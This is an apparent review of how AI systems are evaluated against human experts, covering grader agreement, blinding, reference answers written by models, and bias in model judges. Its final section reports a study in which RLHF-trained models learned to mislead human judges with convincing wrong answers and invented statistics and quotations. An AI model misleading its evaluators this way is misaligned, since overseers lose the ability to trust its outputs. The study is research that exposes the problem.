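At launch, the graders agreed 94.4% of the time, largely because nearly everything failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time, so the figure doesn't show that these graders were more reliable than GDPval's experts, who agreed 71% of the time. When the graders compared pairs of AI deliverables, they agreed on 56.9% of verdicts, where chance would give 33%. This is a kappa of about 0.35, close to that of the GDPval experts. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on passes to fall as the systems improved, so a pass rate of 41% needs more careful grading than one of 2.5%.

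The graders could also see which work was the professional's, because it served as the reference. The grading was therefore not blind, but this suits a test of whether work reaches a known standard. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every deliverable that the graders had passed, which was sensible because a few mistaken passes could double a system's score.

### What score would another expert get?

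These results are easier to interpret if we know how a second expert would have done against the first. Two equally good experts would win equally often, so with 20% ties, each would win 40% of the comparisons and win or tie 60%. A system that wins or ties 50% would then be behind the expert, even though 50% looks like parity. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so it lost more often than it won, whatever the share of ties.

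The same reasoning applies to the Remote Labor Index, where a system doesn't need to pass 100% of the projects to match a freelancer. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, a second freelancer as good as the first would equal or beat the first one's work on about 60% of the projects. The second freelancer would pass fewer if a client would have rejected some of their work. So a score of 41.3% may be closer to a typical professional's level than it seems. An evaluator could test this by paying a second professional to do some of the same projects and having graders judge that work the same way they judge a system's.

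An average close to parity can also combine very different results. If a test has equal numbers of history and medicine questions, a system that always beats the expert on history and always loses on medicine has a win rate of 50%, even though it is not close to parity in either subject.

### Time, tools and a fair chance for the expert

How much time the expert should have depends on the claim being tested. If a company says its system answers patients better than a doctor does between appointments, the doctor should have about five minutes and whatever is normally on the desk. If the company says its system is as good as a specialist, the specialist needs enough time to look things up and revise, and perhaps a colleague to check the result. In both cases the expert should know what the judges will look for and roughly how long the answer should be.

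WebGPT's demonstrators had the same text-based browser as the system, which made the comparison fair in that respect. Nakano and colleagues concluded that the system used the browser as well as people did. This is a narrower claim than saying the system was as good as an expert, who might have gone straight to a textbook or not needed to search.

### Can the judges tell who wrote what?

Removing models' names does not guarantee blinding. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the file names but left the content alone, since changing it would have changed the work they were testing. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

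A judge who recognises the machine's answer may rate it lower, or may trust it more. An evaluator can check whether judges recognise it by asking them, after each verdict, which answer they think a person wrote. If they are right about half the time, the blinding worked. If they are right 80% of the time, the win rate may partly reflect their opinion of machines, although they may also have recognised the expert's answer because it was better. The evaluator could then give both answers the same layout, remove phrases that reveal the author and have new judges compare them.

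Even perfect blinding doesn't stop style from influencing the verdict. On AA-Briefcase, an office-work test in Anthropic's table of results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.2% and Google's Gemini 4 scored 61.8% when marked against a list of requirements. Yet Claude's Elo rating on the same test was 189 points higher, which corresponds to winning about three comparisons in four. The two measures evidently assess different qualities. An evaluator who had only the Elo ratings would think Claude was much better at the job, although both systems met about the same share of the requirements.

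### Mistakes that a win rate hides

A comparison doesn't reveal an error that both answers share. WebGPT and its demonstrators used the same search engine, so if the top results repeated a popular mistake, both answers could repeat it too, and one of them would still win. The judges were supposed to check whether the sources supported each claim, not to do their own research. On TruthfulQA, a deliberately difficult set of questions designed around common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, a lower share than for people. A system can therefore beat people's answers on one test and be less truthful than people on another. An evaluator can catch shared errors by having another specialist check both answers to a sample of the questions against independent sources.

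A win rate can also hide rare but serious mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losses were. The experts called about 3% of these losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They judged about another 26% unfit for use. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's work.

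If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, these catastrophic losses amount to nearly 2% of all its work. The true rate could be higher, because the experts reviewed only losses, and work that won can also contain dangerous mistakes. They didn't review the professionals' work in the same way, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 was more dangerous than a person. Someone choosing a medical system would want that comparison more than the win rate. The comparison would need a large sample, because an evaluator who checks 220 answers and finds no dangerous ones can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1.4%.

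### When the system usually wins

As systems improve, their win rates against an expert become less useful for telling them apart. If one system wins 95% of 200 comparisons and another wins 97%, the first has lost ten and the second six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models, although using a model as the opponent introduces that model's biases.

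Judges' errors also limit how high a win rate can go. Suppose there are no ties and every judge is equally likely to choose the worse answer in every pair. Judges who agree with each other 71% of the time, as in GDPval, would then choose the better answer about 82% of the time, so a system whose work was always better than the professional's would win only about 82% of its comparisons. In practice, judges make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better, so the limit should rise as the gap widens. But a system that stays at around 80% may already be better nearly every time, and the evaluator can check by asking several more experts to judge the comparisons it lost.

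## Can a stronger model supply the reference?

Evaluators often have a strong model write the reference answer, mainly because experts are slow and expensive. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) worked with business and finance experts to produce 160 questions with reference answers, at about an hour per question. A model can answer 160 questions in minutes, and can do it again when the questions change.

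In some fields, a model may also write better answers than the experts an evaluator can find. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes a 2026 test that OpenAI designed to evaluate its own product. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 and doctors scored 43.7, although the doctors had unlimited time and internet access. The GDPval researchers suggested using stronger models as opponents once systems regularly beat the professionals.

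A mistake in a model-written reference matters more when the judge uses the reference as an answer key than when the judge compares it with the system's answer as a competitor. A competent judge can reject a competing answer that is wrong, but is expected to follow the key even when it is wrong.

### One opponent for every system

Comparing every pair among 20 systems takes 190 pairings, while comparing each system with one fixed model takes at most 20. AlpacaEval (2023) and Arena-Hard (2024), two widely used tests of language models, used a fixed model. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. In its second version, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo both wrote the reference responses and judged each system's responses against them, and the system's score was its win rate.

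A ranking made this way is trustworthy only if another opponent would have produced much the same order. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* by using each of 20 systems in turn as the fixed opponent. Only 20% of the systems held the same position in all 20 rankings, but an average of 61% held the same position in any two. Two rankings could still be very similar, because four swaps between neighbours would be enough to move the remaining eight or so systems.

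The verdicts contained some cycles on individual instructions but none in the averages over all instructions. The average win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude, but it won 72%. Claude would therefore have scored 28% against GPT-4-Turbo and 32% against GPT-4o, although those two systems had tied with each other.

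Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model. They measured the benefit by correlating each ranking with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. Those correlations are equivalent to ordering the following numbers of pairs, out of 190, differently from the human ranking.

| Method | Without a correction for length | With a correction for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
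| One fixed opponent | 35 | 17 |
| Every pair compared | 30 | 13 |

Comparing every pair helped, but correcting for answer length helped much more. An evaluator who can't compare every pair can get most of the benefit by matching each new system with opponents close to its level. For a leaderboard of 20, this takes about five pairings per new system instead of 19, and the resulting rankings were nearly as close to the human ranking as those from comparing every pair.

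### Why the best model makes a poor opponent

The strongest available model is a poor choice of opponent because it separates other systems badly. Suppose system A would beat system B 60% of the time. Against an opponent halfway between them in strength, the Bradley–Terry model predicts win rates of 55% for A and 45% for B. Against an opponent that beats both of them about 95% of the time, it predicts 6% and 4%. Chance variation is also smaller at such low win rates, but not by enough to make up for the narrower gap. The evaluator therefore needs about five times as many questions to tell A from B, and the same is true with an opponent that loses to both about 95% of the time.

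In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they tried 22 models as the fixed opponent on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. The table gives results for three of these opponents, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The percentages, calculated from the published correlations, are the share of system pairs that came out in a different order.

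| Fixed opponent | Strength among the 22 | Different from comparing every pair | Different from Chatbot Arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | Strongest | 9% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Middle | 2% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Weak | 9% | 28% |
| None (every pair compared) | | 0% | 25% |

With a middling opponent, the ranking was as close to the human one as when the judge compared every pair. The remaining disagreement, about a quarter of all pairs, comes from differences between the automated judge and human voters, so extra pairings don't remove it. A badly chosen opponent increases the disagreement. Across five judges, the gap between the best and worst opponents was at least as large as the gap between the best and worst judges.

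OpenAI's o3 beat every other system on about 500 of the 750 prompts. On those prompts, the other systems could be told apart only by whether they had lost slightly or clearly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a prompt as informative about two systems if they get different verdicts against the same opponent. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the opponent and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share for any opponent. If one system does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, an evaluator needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That requires about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3, but the test has only 750.

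They advise comparing all the pairs when there are only three systems, since that takes three pairings, the same number as comparing each system with an outside model. For a longer list, the evaluator can try several opponents on ten prompts, which was enough to identify the least informative ones. If the goal is to learn whether a new system beats a particular rival, that rival is the right opponent, however strong it is.

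A middling opponent becomes weak as systems improve, so the evaluator has to replace it from time to time. This conflicts with keeping the same opponent for years so that scores stay comparable. The evaluator can link the old scale to the new one by comparing several systems with both opponents before dropping the old opponent.

### Can a judge grade what it cannot answer?

The main concern with an answer key written by a model is whether it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test whose keys came from GPT-4, and found that 15 of the keys were wrong or inconsistent. They corrected these and added their 160 finance questions. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer, failing it if any part was wrong. The researchers discarded the 13% of answers on which the analysts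 reached no clear verdict.

Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, each judge was given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It did this with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, or with one written by a person. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the analysts, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly.

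| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: own | Answered correctly: human | Answered incorrectly: no reference | Answered incorrectly: own | Answered incorrectly: human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
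| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Writing its own reference helped every judge, but only on questions it could answer. If the correct answer came first as often as second, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.16 on the questions it couldn't answer means it picked the correct answer only 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives about 92% with a human reference. An evaluator who looked only at overall agreement could miss this weakness, because a strong judge answers most questions correctly.

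These figures somewhat exaggerate the value of human references. The analysts saw the same references when they marked the answers, so a mistake in a reference could have led the analysts and the judge to agree on the wrong mark. But the experts had verified each finance answer at least twice, and such mistakes are unlikely to explain a rise from 0.16 to 0.83.

The human references helped because they were correct, not because of how people write. When Krumdick and colleagues used only GPT-4o references that people had verified as correct, most of the difference between human and model references disappeared. A model can therefore draft the references if a person verifies them. GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly, so experts would still have had to correct or write nearly a third of the references. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but evaluators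 also write harder questions for newer models, and experts would again have to correct the references those models got wrong.

### Letting experts choose and a model merge

An expert can also build a reference from several systems' answers. *DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 medical research questions contributed by 11 biomedical experts.

1. Four systems that search the literature answered each question. The researchers put the answers into a common format and hid which system had written each one.
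2. The expert who had contributed the question rated the four answers and chose one or more as candidates for the reference.
3. The team checked the sources cited in the chosen answers, and replaced any answer that cited sources nobody could trace.
4. If no single answer was good enough, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro merged several into one.
5. Experts and GPT-5.2-pro both reviewed the result and sent it back for revision until both accepted it.

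This is less work for an expert than writing a report from scratch, and the final text can include good points from different systems. But the reference then resembles the systems it came from. The experts picked the team's own system, DeepER-Med, as best or joint best on 60 questions, compared with 43 for the runner-up. Grading the same four systems against these references would therefore give DeepER-Med an unfair advantage. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their own comparison by having experts judge the answers directly.

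GPT-5.2-pro could send an answer back during the final review, so an expert might have had to change a correct statement before the model accepted it. An evaluator who copies the procedure could let the expert overrule the model and record each time this happens. If all four systems missed the same important trial, merging their answers won't supply it, so the expert has to notice that it's missing.

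### Can doctors still improve the answers?

Having an expert edit a model's answer is only worthwhile if the edits improve it. OpenAI tested this with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations created with 262 doctors. GPT-4.1 marked the answers against medical criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, and that doctors who wrote without a model's help scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than doctors' answers.

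The model's answers can score higher even when doctors find something to correct in them. A doctor might remove a dangerous piece of advice but also cut several harmless details that earn marks, lowering the total. Doctors also don't normally write long chat-style answers, as OpenAI acknowledges. GPT-4.1 was also marking its own answers. Its marks matched doctors' judgements about as well as doctors matched each other, but it could still have been slightly biased towards its own answers.

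HealthBench is a reason not to assume that an expert's version of an answer is better than a model's. To check, an evaluator can have experts edit a few dozen model answers, then ask other specialists to compare the edited and original versions without knowing which is which. If the specialists don't prefer the edited versions, the experts' time is better spent checking facts than rewriting.

### When the reference and the answer share a mistake

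One of the faulty MT-Bench keys concerns a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 made a sign error and gave the area as 0 instead of 3. A judge who follows this key will fail a system that answers 3 and pass one that makes the same sign error.

Suppose a model writes keys for 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A developer then trains a system on other answers by the same model, and the system picks up some of the model's mistakes. If the system often repeats errors that are in the key, its agreement with the key can rise while its correctness falls.

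| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and key both correct | 64 | 70 |
| System correct, key wrong | 16 | 5 |
| System and key make the same mistake | 0 | 15 |
| **Correct answers** | **80** | **75** |
| **Answers that agree with the key** | **64** | **85** |

The retrained system is five points worse, but its score has gone up by 21. A system that answered all 100 questions correctly would score 80, so it would rank below the retrained one.

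A judge that gets a question wrong will often make the same mistake in its reference and in its answer, and so find the two agree. Tests by Krumdick and colleagues provide some evidence of this. When judges marked single answers, they passed their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. The gap was particularly large when the judge had no reference or had written its own, and a human reference reduced it.

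An evaluator can lower the risk by taking the answer key from a model unrelated to the systems being tested. This doesn't help with mistakes that most models make, such as repeating a popular misconception. Asking several models and keeping the majority answer has the same weakness.

### Do automated judges prefer text like their own?

A judge may also favour familiar writing even when the answer contains no shared mistake. The best-known study of this is by Panickssery and colleagues (2024). According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), it found that leading models could recognise their own outputs and favoured them, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. It also found that additional training strengthened both tendencies.

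Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that some of this was guessing. When a question is too hard for a model, it tends to write a bad answer and is also poor at judging other answers, so it may choose its own because it can't tell which is better. They therefore measured how often each judge chose its own inferior answer, and subtracted how often it chose another model's inferior answer to the same question.

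| Judge, on AlpacaEval questions | Chose its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest model chose at random and had no preference for its own text. The larger Qwen model made fewer mistakes but chose its own inferior answers about twice as often as other models' inferior answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance after the correction. Even the remaining excess may not all be self-preference, because some losing answers are worse than others. If a strong judge's losing answers are closer in quality to the winner than other models' losing answers are, they are easier to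 mistake for the better answer.

Model judges may prefer model-written text in general, not just their own. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites research in which the bias persisted when a different model did the judging, which suggests a preference for familiar text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models shared a preference for model-written text, but found no detectable extra preference for their own.

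If models share a preference for the style they write in, replacing the judge with another company's model won't remove a system's advantage over a human expert. The preference affects a comparison between two systems less, because both answers have that style. When every system is compared with the same opponent, a judge that favours the opponent's text lowers every system's win rate but doesn't necessarily change their ranking. The ranking is more likely to change if one system's style is very similar to the opponent's, because the judge would favour that system's text too.

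### Answers that are better than the reference

A wrong reference answer hurts a strong system most, because a strong system is most likely to be right where the reference is wrong. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges deliberately wrong references, the judges marked more correct answers wrong, though they sometimes disregarded the reference. References taken from unrelated questions did not have this effect. A nearly correct reference can therefore do more harm than an irrelevant one or none at all, probably because the judge is less likely to reject it.

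When the reference is an opponent, a better answer can win, but only if the judge recognises that it is better. This becomes harder as the tested system overtakes the judge. An evaluator can have people label some of the answers and use those labels to correct the automated judge's verdicts on the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

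### What human checking can catch

People are well placed to catch mistakes they can verify without redoing the whole answer, for example by repeating a calculation, checking whether a cited paper supports the claim, or looking up a date. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the answer shows what is missing. Plausible errors are also harder to catch in a field where the model outperforms the person checking it.

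Checkers may also approve a fluent draft too readily. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that asking people to correct model-made evaluation material leads to rubber-stamping, and proposes that people take the lead in writing the key facts, with help from software. An evaluator can apply this to a reference by asking the expert to write down the essential points and the expected conclusion before reading the model's draft. The expert can then check the draft against this independent list and is more likely to notice what is missing.

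The evaluator can measure how well experts check the drafts by planting errors in some of them. Suppose the experts find 15 of 20 planted errors (75%) and 12 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the drafts contained about 16 genuine errors, and about four remain. Genuine errors are probably harder to spot than invented ones, which would make four an underestimate, so the planted errors should include real mistakes from earlier models' answers.

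An evaluator who doesn't have time to check every reference should start with those on which models from different companies disagree, since at least one model must be wrong if the question has a single correct answer. The evaluator should also check a random sample of the rest. If the models agree on 160 references and experts find two wrong in a sample of 40, about eight of the 160 are likely to be wrong, and comparing the models with each other would have revealed none of them.

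## Who is able to judge the answers?

Experts who check a reference or choose between two answers must be able to recognise a good answer. This is harder when the answer is a page of explanation than when it is a date or a name, and researchers working on long-form question answering soon encountered this difficulty.

### Judges who didn't know the subject

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) describes a system that searched Wikipedia and wrote paragraph-length answers to questions. The questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", the Reddit forum that also supplied WebGPT's questions. Volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, compared answers in pairs. They could look things up on Wikipedia and took about two minutes per pair.

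In interviews afterwards, the volunteers said they often didn't know the subject and struggled to tell whether an answer was correct. Long answers made this harder, especially when part of an answer was right and the rest repeated or contradicted it. The volunteers still clearly preferred human writing. With one setting of the system, they chose the forum's answer in 68% of comparisons and the system's in 14%.

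Krishna and colleagues gave a question-answering system random Wikipedia passages to work from instead of relevant ones, and volunteers who compared the two sets of answers had almost no preference. With one setting of the system, they chose the answers based on relevant passages slightly more often (40% against 33%), and with another they chose those based on random passages slightly more often (37% against 31%). The volunteers were probably right that the answers were about equally good, because automatic measures of the text hardly differed either, which suggests that the system was ignoring the passages. But the verdicts alone could not have shown this, because judges who can't tell good answers from bad ones would also split evenly.

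Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields instead. The experts made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers and wrote a paragraph to explain each choice, taking 15 to 30 minutes per question. Some pairs were two forum answers, and others were a forum answer and one by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Xu and colleagues could measure agreement between experts in the four fields that had more than one.

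| Field | Experts | Kappa | Preferred GPT-3 to the forum's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 3 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Biology | 3 | 0.52 | 53% |
| Physics | 2 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Economics | 2 | 0.40 | 90% |

With only 20 questions per field, the differences between these kappas are uncertain. But most of the kappas are higher than those for machine translation, even though the texts were longer. The experts spent far more time on each comparison.

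Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 written by the contractors who had judged WebGPT's answers. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the contractors 20. The experts named completeness as a deciding reason 12 times and the contractors 6. The contractors were more likely to base their decision on conciseness or specific detail, which a reader can assess without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding reason in both groups.

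The two groups judged different questions, and the experts wrote explanations about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. But the contractors mentioned conciseness more often even though they wrote less, so the groups probably had different priorities.

Two of the explanations show how subject knowledge helps in judging answers. One expert rejected an answer about blood clots because it wrongly said that blood thinners break clots down. Another preferred an answer that gave both hormonal and environmental causes of baldness to one that gave a single theory, but noted that both left out genetics. The expert's preference alone would not have revealed that omission.

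### Five experts and 600 comparisons

Many systems now search the scientific literature and write whole reports, which take even longer to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for such reports, match experts' preferences. An automated judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four marks, and the benchmark averages them.

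- Answer recall is the share of points on a checklist that the report covers. Models write the checklist.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Five experts, four with a doctorate and one with a master's degree, compared reports from six systems on computer science questions. In each comparison, they read three reports on the same question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes and produced three pairwise judgements, so 200 comparisons produced 600 judgements. Two experts judged every comparison.

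The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues also report 82.9% agreement, which they say gives half credit when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. This can't be right as described, because half credit on all of the remaining 45% of pairs would raise the total only to 77.5%. The figure would fit if those pairs earned full credit. In that case, the experts chose opposite winners in 17.1% of pairs, and half credit would give about 69% agreement. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time under the same half-credit rule, so these experts were probably about as consistent.

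Hwang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well the benchmark's scores matched the experts' preferences. The comparison uses each system's average results at the system level and individual reports at the answer level.

| | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System level | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| System level, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Answer level | 0.25 | 0.36 |

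The benchmark was more useful for ranking systems than for predicting which of two reports an expert would prefer. But the system-level figures are imprecise, because there were only six systems and swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking changes tau by 0.13.

Much of the disagreement concerned Elicit, a commercial research assistant that the benchmark ranked second and the experts fifth. Hwang and colleagues had put every report into the same format to hide its source, and they suspect this made Elicit's reports less readable. Whether or not they are right, leaving out a system that causes much of the disagreement would improve the correlation. An evaluator could test their explanation by showing experts Elicit's reports in the original format.

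The choice of systems also affected how often the experts agreed with each other. They gave the same verdict 55.3% of the time when comparing the two best systems, which were close in quality, and 73.1% of the time when comparing the best and worst. The automated judge's agreement with the experts rose even more, from 43.4% to 83.7%. A benchmark's developers can therefore report high agreement with experts simply because they tested it on systems that were easy to tell apart.

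### What the experts were looking for

Hwang and colleagues tested whether the four marks measure what they are supposed to by having experts judge each criterion separately and choose the report they preferred. In one setting, four experts picked questions close to their own field. In the other, all five wrote questions about research they knew intimately and judged the answers. The table shows how often the automated judge's marks gave the same pairwise verdict as the expert.

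| Automated judge's mark | Near their field: expert's preference | Near their field: expert's mark for the same criterion | Own questions: expert's preference | Own questions: expert's mark for the same criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
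| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

The results for answer recall show why the criteria need separate judgements. The automated judge's marks for coverage matched the experts' own marks for coverage about 60% of the time, but matched the experts' preferences only a quarter of the time. The judge was measuring coverage reasonably well, and the experts were choosing their favourite report mostly for other reasons.

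The experts weighted the criteria differently, although they used the same definitions. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own marks for relevance and coverage, while another's followed those for citation recall and relevance.

Some of the disagreement about citations arose because the automated judge and the experts were checking different claims. Each expert had chosen five to eight claims that seemed central to the report. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked the same 80 claims as the judge. They agreed with it 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation supported it. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient.

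### Why experts agreed less on their own questions

The automated judge's average mark matched the experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs when the questions were near their field, but on only 57.3% when the experts had written the questions. The answer-level correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.25. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can replace a researcher with general knowledge of a field but not a specialist. People who write a question about their own research know which papers matter and how much evidence a claim needs, and a checklist written by models may not reflect that knowledge.

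A second experiment supports this explanation. Hwang and colleagues showed the experts 151 passages on which they and the automated judge had disagreed about relevance, with the judge's reasoning where it was available. The experts could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference a matter of opinion. They kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time, both on their own questions and on questions near their field. They switched more often on questions near their field and called the difference subjective more often on their own questions. Some switches may have corrected a mistake, and others may have been deference to a fluent explanation.

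But the evidence for the main conclusion is thin. The first setting had only 60 pairs and the second only 75, so a gap of 7.7 percentage points is well within sampling error. The second setting also had different questions, an extra expert and another system in place of Elicit. Agreement about relevance actually rose when experts judged answers to their own questions. The explanation is plausible, but it needs a larger test in which specialists and near-specialists judge the same reports.

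Hwang and colleagues advise evaluators to choose judges according to the purpose of the evaluation. Near-specialists can judge how well a report would serve a general researcher, but checking whether its details are right needs people who work on the subject.

### When is disagreement a mistake?

A much larger set of comparisons comes from Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. At least three people compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, in Chinese and English. All 16 judges had at least a master's degree. They were not necessarily specialists in the subject, but they could skip pairs outside their expertise. They had to choose a winner, and many of the choices were close because Lv and colleagues had kept only the two best reports for each question.

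On average, two judges agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. Agreement varied by field, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Lv and colleagues attribute this to some fields being easier to verify and others more subjective. The two reports in each pair may also have differed more in quality in some fields than in others.

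High agreement in law does not mean that the winning reports were more accurate. The instructions listed four qualities: alignment with the question, usefulness, completeness and coherence. Accuracy was not listed separately, although judges had to check whether citations supported the claims. Lv and colleagues had also already removed reports with evident factual errors.

The overall agreement of 71.4% could arise in different ways. Some pairs may be toss-ups while all judges agree on the rest, or every pair may have a better report that each judge sometimes fails to pick. The table shows what each explanation would imply.

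| | Some pairs are toss-ups | Every pair has a better report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption | 57% are toss-ups, and judges always agree on the rest | Each judge finds the better report 83% of the time |
| Agreement between two judges | 71% | 71% |
| Three judges unanimous | 57% | 57% |
| Typical split among ten judges | 5 to 5 or 10 to 0 | 8 to 2 |
| Best possible match with the majority of three | 71% | 92% |

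Lv and colleagues found that three judges were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, which fits both explanations equally well. They treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling on how well a model could predict the majority verdict, but this is true only if the disagreements come from toss-ups. An evaluator could check whether they do by having ten people judge a few dozen of the same pairs.

A 5 to 5 split can have more than one cause. Half of the judges may want brevity and the other half detail, or all ten may be guessing. If the same judges compare the two answers again a month later, those with a real preference will mostly repeat their verdict, while those who were guessing will reverse it about half the time.

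The experts' reasons also help the evaluator interpret disagreements. If two experts disagree because one thinks blood thinners dissolve clots, a medical reference can show that this expert is wrong. If they disagree about whether a short answer is better than a fuller one, both may be right for different readers. The evaluator can record each expert's verdict and reason independently, then show the experts each other's reasons, let them revise their verdicts, and check any factual disputes. If the experts still have different priorities, the evaluator should keep both verdicts and say what kind of reader each represents.

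Xu and colleagues go further and argue that an overall score for a long answer is not meaningful, because judges weigh its qualities differently. That seems too strong, because a hospital that can buy only one system has to weigh accuracy against clarity. But it can set the weights itself, for instance by requiring a minimum level of accuracy, instead of leaving them to each judge.

### Wrong answers that people learned to accept

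Evaluators can tell that something is uncertain when judges disagree, but not when a wrong answer convinces everyone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes such convincing wrong answers more likely. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually begins by training a reward model to imitate people's judgements. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

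Wen and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Then 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, including teachers, writers and editors, judged the model's answers to 250 questions. They could consult the passage, had three minutes per question, and earned twice as much for a correct judgement. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

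| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers accepted, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted, reward from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| All judgements that were mistaken, reward from similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| All judgements that were mistaken, reward from Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% |

Training barely changed the model's accuracy, but it raised people's approval of its answers by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the second. With the first reward model, people were mistaken 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The trained model's invented statistics and quotations looked more convincing than the untrained model's, and its arguments were less likely to contradict themselves.

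In a similar experiment, ten students with programming experience judged computer programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests, yet the share of faulty programs they accepted also rose, from 29.6% to 47.9%.

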